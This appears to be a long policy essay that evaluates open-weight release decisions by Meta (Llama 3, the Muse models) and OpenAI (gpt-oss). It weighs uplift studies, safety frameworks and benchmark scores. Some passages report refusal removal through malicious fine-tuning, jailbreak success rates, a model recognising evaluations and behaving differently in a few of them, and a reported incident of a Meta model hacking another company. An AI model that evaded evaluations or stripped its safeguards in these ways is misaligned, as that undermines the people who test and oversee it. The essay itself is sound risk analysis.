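| Task | Break into a simulated network in one hour | Write a plan for a fictitious attack in six hours |
| Comparison | The same people on a similar challenge, with internet access only | Other teams with internet access only |
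| Help from AI | Llama 3 405B as a chatbot, plus the internet | Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and code tools, plus the internet |
| Result | No significant uplift | No significant uplift |

In the cyber study, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) counted how many phases of an attack each volunteer completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on it. Novices completed 22% more phases with Llama's help and finished each about nine minutes faster. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's change was statistically significant; the volunteers' results varied enough that chance could plausibly explain it. No novice finished every phase, with or without the model.

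A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. Researchers who compare *n* people with themselves have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 × *s*/√*n* at the usual 5% significance level, where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual changes. With 31 people, that is about half of *s*, so Wan and colleagues would often have missed a smaller but real gain for novices. They acknowledged that they could detect only large effects.

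Another problem was that every volunteer used the model second. What they learned in the first hour may have helped them in the second, which would exaggerate the model's help. They may also have done worse because the session was running into their next meeting, or because they let the model finish long answers for the observers' benefit, which would hide some of its help. Meta could have separated these effects from the model's by giving half of the volunteers the model first.

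The chemical and biological study had a sounder design, with separate control teams. Specialists scored each plan on scientific accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and likelihood of success. Meta's researchers found no significant uplift overall, in chemical or biological scenarios separately, or with either the 70- or 405-billion-parameter model. They concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

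The researchers said that a preliminary study had shown their sample to be large enough, but they did not publish the number of teams, the scores or the margins of error. Readers therefore can't tell how large an uplift the main study could have missed. That study assessed written plans rather than laboratory work, and included no highly trained teams. The researchers also did not report whether they had first removed the model's refusals, as an attacker with the weights could.

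Meta also tested Llama 3 without human attackers. In a simulated ransomware attack, the model, acting by itself, found open ports but failed at every attempt to exploit a weakness. Wan and colleagues had not fine-tuned it for the task or given it more elaborate prompting, and they warned that determined attackers who did so might get further. In simulated phishing conversations, human judges rated the largest Llama 3 model 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than the alternatives.

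Meta therefore compared Llama 3 with web search when testing for hacking and weapons planning, but with other AI models, including Alibaba's already open Qwen 2, when testing for phishing. Either comparison is reasonable, but the combined results don't show how much Llama 3 added beyond any single baseline. Taken separately, the tests do support the modest conclusion that, in mid-2024, the model gave no dramatic help to people who already had a search engine.

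### Whether large actors can check small ones

Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms from public information. He thought people's safety would then depend on the balance of power. If everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. As evidence, he cited Meta's social networks, where the company's stronger AI systems catch people who attack with weaker ones.

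This argument may hold in cybersecurity, where a defender with more computing power can search its own software for flaws and fix them first. It is less convincing elsewhere. Meta can see what people post on Facebook and delete it, but a government sees little of what someone does in a private laboratory. Gopal and colleagues wrote that attack is easier than defence in biotechnology. New variants of the COVID-19 virus spread worldwide in weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year. More computing power might shorten the search for a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

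Even if large actors can keep small ones in check, that doesn't by itself justify publishing weights. Institutions that win by having more AI than their attackers would do even better with models those attackers can't get. Zuckerberg needed to show that many defenders would lack good models if developers kept them closed. That may be true of small hospitals or poor countries, but his argument relies on large actors.

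Zuckerberg argued that withholding the weights of American models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. He wrote that it would leave the best models to a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and start-ups went without.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Reuters could not confirm how capable it was. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its terms. Meta also called a single, outdated version of Llama irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, pointed out that the researchers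 had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, very few for a language model.

Meta had a fair point about scale, since the report gave no evidence that Llama had given the Chinese army an important new ability. But Meta's terms had not stopped the researchers, who did not need to steal the weights because Meta had already published them. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, an exception to its ban on military uses.

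### How benefits entered the 2025 framework

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) said for the first time at what point it would refuse to release a model. At the AI summit in Seoul the previous May, it had promised to set such limits. The framework also answered, 20 months late, the senators' question about which models Meta would keep from the public.

The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, then describes threat scenarios that could lead to them. It rates a model's risk as moderate, and may release the model, if the model would give no significant uplift towards any scenario. If the uplift is significant, the risk is high, and Meta keeps the model private until it has reduced the risk to moderate. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario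 and Meta cannot prevent this, the risk is critical and Meta stops development.

Meta considers benefits only for models below the critical level, where it says it will take both risks and benefits into account in deciding how to develop and release a model. Because the rule for high-risk models forbids release however large the benefits, benefits can affect release decisions only at the moderate level. Meta says that considering them helps it choose safeguards that reduce significant risks while keeping the model useful. It doesn't say how much benefit would justify a given risk. It explains that benefits emerge slowly, that the value of scientific research is hard to quantify, and that judging the social importance of economic gains is partly subjective. These difficulties are real, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether Meta weighed a particular release correctly. Meta's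 senior managers make the final judgement on uplift, without fixed numerical limits.

The definitions make the limits looser than they first appear. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that model, so if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither would reach the critical level. Meta also defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The Llama 3 studies had compared the model with the internet alone, so uplift measured against the new baseline will usually be smaller. In its later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", a test that a model can meet even when others like it exist.

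Meta tightened its testing in one respect, promising to test models with the tools an attacker might add to them, which Wan and colleagues had mostly left out of their tests. It also argued that openness reduces risk because outsiders assess the released models. Their findings can improve the next model, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the model they assessed.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. But it objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that the framework covered only misuse and ignored the catastrophes that AI agents acting with some independence might cause. The omission is odd because Zuckerberg had said in his letter that most concerns about AI involve unintended harm.

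Meta's public case relied increasingly on national interest. In the accompanying post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta called open-source AI essential to America's technological leadership, economic growth and national security. The post offered no new evidence for this and did not answer Withers's objection that rivals gain from the same weights.

### Zuckerberg becomes more careful

In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed the largest, Behemoth, which it said was still in training. Llama had not taken the lead that Zuckerberg predicted for that year.

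On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg published another letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that would surpass human intelligence. He still wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible, but he expected it to raise "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A Meta spokesperson said that the company's position on open source had not changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models. Zuckerberg had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not open a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made this irresponsible. But in his July 2024 letter he argued that wide availability would be safer even once individuals could use AI to create new kinds of harm. In 2025 he did not say whether he still believed that.

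## Meta's Muse models in 2026, first withheld and then opened

Zuckerberg had written in 2025 that Meta would be careful about what it opened, and the company's next model was closed. On April 8, 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division the company had set up the year before. People could use Muse Spark through Meta AI, the company's assistant, but could not download the weights. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Two days earlier, sources had told the news site Axios that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expected some of the largest new models to stay proprietary (*Scoop*, 2026). Six months after introducing Muse Spark, Meta published the weights of a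 newer version.

### The rules Meta set itself in April

Meta also replaced its 2025 safety framework on launch day, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as more rigorous. The 2025 framework measured how much a model would help people who already had other AI models. The new one, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, counts only catastrophes that people could not bring about today without general-purpose AI, and its main hacking scenarios consider whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. This baseline does not change when a competitor releases a stronger model, so Meta has less room to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to others like it.

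Meta also promised more testing before an open release than before a closed one. For a hosted model, its testers consider attackers who can only send requests and try to get around the model's refusals (jailbreaking). For an open-weight model, they also consider attackers who train the model further. Meta said that before publishing weights, it would itself train the model in the dangerous skills to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It also promised to promptly update a model's published safety report if the model moved from closed to open deployment.

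### How Muse Spark went from high risk to moderate

Meta explained its rating in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28. Meta first rates the model without its safeguards, then decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", the level a launch still requires.

For chemical and biological weapons, the testers measured scientific knowledge and skill at fixing failed laboratory work. Spark did about as well as closed rivals, scoring 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, against 49.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On tests of the difficulties that would normally stop a real attacker, it scored 66.7 for chemical threats, 50.0 for biological threats and 92.0 for carrying out an operation. Meta could not rule out that Spark would contribute materially to an attack, and rated the unprotected model high risk.

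This was a precautionary judgement, since Meta had failed to rule out a danger but had not demonstrated one. Meta had also run the bottleneck tests on three open models that it did not name, and the strongest scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0, close to Spark's results. A developer who compared Spark only with what attackers could already download might have argued that its weights would add little, but Meta still rated Spark high risk.

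It then described three kinds of safeguard: refusals on dangerous topics, systems that detect and deter people who persistently try to misuse the model, and monitoring of users' behaviour over long periods. Detection and monitoring are system-level safeguards. Some refusals come from the model's training, but Meta's framework also allows for separate systems that block dangerous answers after deployment.

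Spark gave a refusal or safe answer to 98.0% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test built around information that could help someone develop biological weapons, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. But Meta ran this test on the deployed system, so Spark's score includes any protection that a downloaded copy would lack. In Meta's cyber misuse test, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model and 8.2% against Meta AI, so the model's own training provided most of the protection. That is better for an open release than if filters had provided it, though trained refusals are fragile too.

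In an example from Meta's framework, a model is safe enough if it gives safe answers to at least 80% of BioTIER prompts in ordinary use and to 40% when testers apply typical jailbreaks. A standard that tolerates so many successful jailbreaks makes most sense when a host can notice and ban someone who keeps trying. In a broader test of forbidden requests, automated attackers who adapted over several turns succeeded against Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Opus 4.6.

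Spark's cyber rating was moderate or lower even before safeguards, because it was a fairly weak hacker. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard hacking test, while Anthropic reported 93.0% for Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set. Spark also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, according to *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which the security firm Irregular published when it announced that it had started working with Meta. A rating based on weak ability should hold up better without Meta's filters than one based on refusals. However, the scores don't show how well Spark could hack after further training.

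The new framework also covers loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Meta rated this risk moderate or lower too, partly because Spark struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. The company then found signs that this awareness had affected Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could in principle make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

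Meta limited its verdict to Spark's use inside Meta AI. It tested what happened when attackers gave Spark tools and multi-step tasks, but treated most of the results as a baseline for the future because Meta AI did not yet let users connect outside tools in that way. In one such test, AgentHarm, Spark complied with 26.0% of harmful requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Meta had made a reasonable case for hosting Spark, but much of it would not have applied to publishing the weights, because anyone who has them can connect any tool they like.

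### Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power

On August 10, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. In his 2024 letter, preventing the concentration of power had been one of several reasons to open models, but in the essay it became the basis of his whole account of safety. He argued that because people's values conflict, a single superintelligence could not be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers aligned it, and that whoever controlled it would dominate everyone else. He claimed that if many people and companies had such systems, they would compete and check each other.

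He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He made the same argument about cybersecurity and business. He also wrote that, from this point of view, the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

In the lawyer example, both sides appear before a judge, rules limit what the winner can do, and neither side can win by surprise. The example depends on these conditions, which biological attacks lack.

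Much of Zuckerberg's argument supports wide access rather than published weights. Billions of people could use a superintelligent assistant in a Meta app while Meta still decided what the assistant would do for them. Publishing weights takes that control away from the developer, so it follows more directly from Zuckerberg's concern than free access does. But he promised only to resume releasing "some" open models, and did not explain how to tell which models must be open to preserve the balance of power. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a commentary on his own website, Jeremy Daly objected that Zuckerberg had offered a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits, or make companies liable for harm. Other critics derided the essay as fantastical, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's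 *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open source approach on AI* (2026).

On deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg repeated his view that defenders would have more computing power than attackers. He said that companies dealing with security incidents, such as Hugging Face, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. He also proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it could secure critical systems before the models were released. OpenAI had made a similar suggestion to NTIA in 2024.

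Zuckerberg was less specific about biology. He noted that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem. He wanted governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". He did not address the fact that a developer cannot adjust its strategy for weights it has already published, which makes waiting for evidence of harm much riskier for open models.

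### Competition with China

Zuckerberg's other main argument was that American models had to lead the open ecosystem. He wrote that companies copy innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is very valuable, and that a policy delaying American releases by one month could add significant risk. He wanted the United States to keep its export controls on chips, reduce restrictions on training data, and leave legal room for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. He opposed restricting foreign open models because he thought that would leave Americans with worse AI.

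He disagreed with his rivals about distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A company that is behind has more to gain by learning from other companies' models, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Withers's 2024 objection is stronger here, because the more valuable a two-month lead is, the more a company gives away by publishing a leading model's weights. Zuckerberg answered that wide distribution spreads systems that carry democratic values. But people can retrain open models, so a government that dislikes those values can try to replace them. His position is more consistent if Meta keeps its best model closed and opens one that is somewhat behind, as it did in October.

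### Muse Glimmer and the ratings Meta inferred

On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, and published its weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Compressed versions run on a powerful personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed the release and recommended the model for privacy, lower costs and experiments. Hugging Face hosts the model, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence about the balance of risks.

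Meta explained its safety reasoning in Glimmer's model card, which a user reproduced on Hugging Face (arpecious, in *Optime 30B*). The company said that Glimmer did not count as "Frontier AI" under its framework because the model was generally less capable than Spark. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, as a precaution, and rated all three risks moderate or lower.

Meta inferred two of those ratings from Spark 1.0's. It reasoned that Glimmer was broadly weaker than Spark 1.0, which had been rated moderate or lower for cyber and loss of control, so Glimmer must deserve the same. This is plausible for cyber, because Spark's rating rested mainly on its limited hacking ability. But "broadly weaker" refers to general ability, and in the card Meta gave no hacking scores for Glimmer and did not report training it to hack before deciding.

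The inference is weaker for loss of control, which depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do, and a smaller model doesn't necessarily behave better. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Such an incident is a reason to test a new model directly in both areas.

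Meta tested Glimmer for chemical and biological risk and compared it with other open models. The table combines the scores Meta published in August with those it published for Spark in April. Kimi K3 is a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test (% correct) | Muse Spark 1.0, closed | Muse Glimmer, open | Kimi K3, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 54.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
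| HPCT (human pathogens) | 55.7 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| VCT (virology) | 49.7 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| WMDP (hazardous chemistry) | 85.6 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 87.3 | 80.2 | 81.9 |

Meta reasoned that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as open models of its size and weaker than larger ones. Meta's separate bottleneck tests also pointed to moderate or lower risk. The comparison with other open models supports releasing Glimmer, but Meta's framework calls for a comparison with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

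In the same table, Kimi K3 beat Spark 1.0 on three of the six tests and lost on the other three. So by August anyone could download a model that scored about as well on these tests as the one Meta had rated high risk in April. A defender of releasing Spark's weights could fairly argue from this that the marginal risk was now small, but it could equally mean that a dangerous model was already in circulation. The tests cover knowledge and troubleshooting, and are weaker evidence of whether either model could help someone through a whole attack.

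### Muse Spark Open

*Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) pointed out that Meta promised to open the weights of Spark 1.2 just five days after launching it closed. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights would follow in the coming weeks, and Meta released them on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta said it would run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers. Unlike Glimmer, it came with Meta's own licence, whose limited commercial terms let many developers, though not all, use it for free.

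Meta briefly justified the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), claiming that open weights bring personal superintelligence to everyone and help safety work advance across the field. It said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own considerations. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model had met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name it had not used in April. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available soon.

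Publishing the Spark Open report after the weights reduces its value, because outsiders could not check Meta's full case until anyone who wanted the weights had been able to take them. Meta had already published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* for Spark 1.1, a closed model it offered through Meta AI and an API.

Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had tested the model against hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI had done before releasing its gpt-oss models. Meta had promised such tests in its April framework. The omission matters because Meta emphasised extra safety training as its safeguard, and outsiders had quickly and cheaply undone such training in Llama 2. Retraining Spark Open would cost far more because of its size, but Meta recommended software for tuning it further. Meta may well have run these tests. If it did, the results are the most important evidence for the release,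 and Meta should have opened the announcement with them.

The cyber rating also needed new evidence. In April, Meta had relied on the gap between Spark's hacking ability and the level that would worry the company. Meta described Spark Open as built for coding, complex software engineering and long, partly autonomous tasks. Those skills overlap with hacking, so version 1.0's low rating is weak evidence about Spark Open's hacking ability.

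### What changed between April and October

By October, Meta had given Spark new training and renamed its framework, and Spark faced stronger open competitors, but Meta did not say in its announcement which of these had changed the decision. If the April rules still applied, Meta could have reached a rating that allowed release in two ways. It could have found that Spark 1.2 was not high risk even without safeguards, which would be surprising because an earlier version was. Or it could have judged that the safeguards inside the weights were strong enough without detection, monitoring or account bans. The emphasis on extra safety training suggests the second explanation. Meta would then have had to show that this training withstands attackers who hold the weights.

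*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports a more general reason that Wang gave Bloomberg: Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, because of security and performance. Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. The April and October decisions therefore look less contradictory, since Meta withheld its best model both times. But when Meta promised in August to open Spark 1.2, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the company's most advanced model on the market. Building a better model also does not reduce the risk that an older one could help a poisoner.

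Commercial motives may explain the timing better. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to give users and the government a political reason to support it. Patience read the August releases as a way to reach hardware that Meta does not control. In April, Axios had called the mixed strategy a hedge that was open enough to win over developers but kept the largest models closed where they gave Meta an edge. Kitson pointed to European law, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. That exemption may not help much with Spark Open, given its size and restrictive licence.

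Wang also expected Chinese developers to use Spark Open, and saw foreign adoption of its core principles as a good thing. Defenders can reasonably argue that these developers would otherwise use Kimi or another Chinese model, so the release does little harm to US security and gives the United States some influence. Meta has published no evidence on either the harm or the influence.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He said Meta's independent directors would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Until then, under the April framework, Wang and the director of alignment and risk had rated the models and approved their launch, which left the decision with the people responsible for building them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled,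 so the directors' independence has limits. Spark Open was an early chance to show how the new arrangement worked, but Meta's announcement did not mention the board.

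## OpenAI's worst-case tests for gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b in dangerous skills before publishing its weights, and it also published the results. Eight months later, Meta promised to train its own models in such skills before release. gpt-oss-120b was the larger of two models that OpenAI released on August 5, 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it had opened other kinds of model in between, such as the speech recogniser Whisper.

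Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had come to think the company was on the "wrong side of history" about openness. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, quoted the phrase and noted that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself. Altman announced the new models in March 2025, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. In July he postponed them indefinitely, saying they needed more safety tests.

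### The benefits OpenAI claimed

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), put performance and low cost first. The larger model could run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, on a device with 16 GB. OpenAI said it had worked with AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake on uses such as hosting the models on their own premises for data security and fine-tuning them on specialised data.

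OpenAI also argued that open models lower barriers for emerging markets, small organisations and sectors short of money. It hoped the release would speed up safety research. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI had deliberately not trained gpt-oss to make those steps look acceptable, which let outsiders study whether reading them is a good way to catch misbehaviour. Finally, OpenAI argued that capable open models made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails". heise took a similar statement by Altman as an allusion to the popular Chinese open-weight models.

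OpenAI also claimed, in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) it published with the weights, that open models might matter most in global health, where privacy and cost are often obstacles. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6 at its highest reasoning setting, close to the score of OpenAI's much more expensive o3.

OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people would gain from these benefits or by how much. The people in emerging markets whom it mentioned would often get a weaker model than gpt-oss-120b's headline scores suggest. In OpenAI's own tests on knowledge questions translated into 14 languages, the model scored 84.6% in French, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba, while o3 scored 78.0% in Yoruba. A clinic that used gpt-oss-120b without web search would also have to allow for errors, because it answered 49% of questions about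 public figures wrongly, against 36% for o4-mini, the hosted model OpenAI most often compared it with.

OpenAI also said it was offering developers the same safety standards as its recent proprietary models. That was roughly true of refusals but less true when a user tried to override the instructions of the business running the model. OpenAI reported in the model card that, in one such test, gpt-oss-120b followed the business's instructions 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI acknowledged the gap and suggested that developers could fine-tune the model to make it more robust.

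### Playing the attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, tried to measure the most harm that gpt-oss could help someone do. They objected that developers had mostly reported how often an open model refuses unsafe requests, which describes only the model as released, while an attacker will use an altered copy. They somewhat overstated how new their approach was, since Google had told NTIA in 2024 that it had fine-tuned Gemma to behave harmfully and then tested it. OpenAI, which had recommended such tests in its own filing, described its procedure in much more detail than Google did.

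The tests used malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one a good deal further. The researchers took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They kept all of these versions private.

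The version without refusals turned down almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI assumed that its refusal training would fail and asked how dangerous the model would then be, so it did not need to show that the training would survive an attack. Unlike Meta's case for hosting Muse Spark, OpenAI's argument therefore also applies to a downloaded copy.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this because they judged that it was far below the threshold and that a little extra training would not change that.

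They compared the altered model with three kinds of baseline:

- Open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also included a research product from the company Perplexity, apparently built on R1, to estimate what web browsing would add to an open model.
- OpenAI's o3, in a version that does not refuse. This stood in for what an attacker could get out of a hosted model by tricking it, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.
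- Human experts, where scores were available.

### The biology results

Most of the biology tests use harmless tasks that resemble the difficult steps in making a weapon, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. The table gives the results Wallace and colleagues reported for the version of gpt-oss they fine-tuned for biology.

| Test | What the model does | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
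|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finds errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finds errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answers questions that usually require hands-on experience | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Writes long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
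| Four tests by SecureBio | Answers specialist questions on pathogens, virology and molecular biology | Varies | About the same on average | Roughly 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |

The model was one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge and about level with it on the tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, although the study's summary suggests that it trailed o3 everywhere. It stayed below the expert scores on the tests of debugging procedures, even though the researchers had built a dataset to improve that skill. It scored above the experts on the long written answers, where the released version got zero because it refuses to answer.

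OpenAI's comparison with open models produced a more mixed result than its conclusion implies. TroubleshootingBench was the test least open to memorisation, because OpenAI had asked biologists to write out procedures they had used themselves and that could not be found online. Both the altered and original versions of gpt-oss beat all three rival open models on it by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI was therefore about to release the best open model available for that skill, even before anyone had trained it to do harm. But the model scored below the 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates (36.4%), and on most tests at least one other open model was already close to the released gpt-oss.

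Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The test design strengthens this conclusion because it probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and rival models. They fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser but did not do the same for R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models.

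The timing of the comparison also helped OpenAI. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and the altered model generally scored higher in SecureBio's tests. Partway through, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both itself and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. SecureBio had already finished, so the outside evidence supports a gain of a few points over R1, while only OpenAI's own tests support the finding that other models had closed the gap. A developer that measures marginal risk against the latest open models can have a stronger case for release as other developers release new ones.

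Wallace and colleagues also tested whether reducing dangerous material in the training data had helped. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced this way, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well in biology. That is less encouraging than the filtering research that Bengio and colleagues cite, but halving some datasets is a mild measure, and a stricter filter might have done more.

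### The hacking results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker must break into a program or decode a message to recover a hidden string of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges and kept a set of professional-level ones for the final test. They also used five simulated networks in which an attacker must chain several steps, from finding a weak point to taking over another machine.

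Fine-tuning improved the model's score on the professional challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. This supports the claim that the models could not run an attack on their own, but because they all failed, the test doesn't show how close each one was to passing.

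Wallace and colleagues had expected browsing to matter, as it had in biology. But the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. In most failures, the model waited too long for slow commands, mishandled its tools, or abandoned approaches that were working, problems that had little to do with hacking.

An attacker can also simply try again, so the researchers estimated how far persistence would get one. They modelled the share of challenges solved within *k* attempts as

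pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent, but if it is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and extra attempts add less. In an invented example, a model with *p* = 0.2 would solve 93% of challenges within 12 attempts if α were 1, but only 54% if α were 0.5. The researchers fitted the formula to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought this would deter someone attacking a live system, where each failure risks discovery. It might not deter a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers.

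Other techniques, such as asking the model to choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Still, better software around a model can reduce the kinds of failures the researchers described, and they acknowledged that their own software was basic. Other people can improve that software for years after a release, so the hacking result, though a good estimate of what gpt-oss could do in August 2025, is a weaker guide to what someone could make it do later.

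### Reconstructing the decision

OpenAI never wrote its reasoning out as a rule, and Wallace and colleagues said that the final judgement was a holistic one that they did not aim to make in their study. But from the model card and the study, the release seems to have depended on three findings:

1. The model as released is below the "High" threshold in all three categories that the framework tracks.
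2. The model is still below "High" in biology and cybersecurity after OpenAI has done its best to make it dangerous.
3. In biology, the release does not significantly advance what open models can already do.

For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

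The case for release depends mostly on the finding that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High". At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and Wallace and colleagues had just shown that a capable attacker could remove the safeguards built into the weights. OpenAI would have had almost no others to offer. The comparison with open models supports the decision, but OpenAI did not say whether it would have withheld a model that was below "High" but well ahead of its open rivals. For hacking, it compared the model only with o3, not with other open models.

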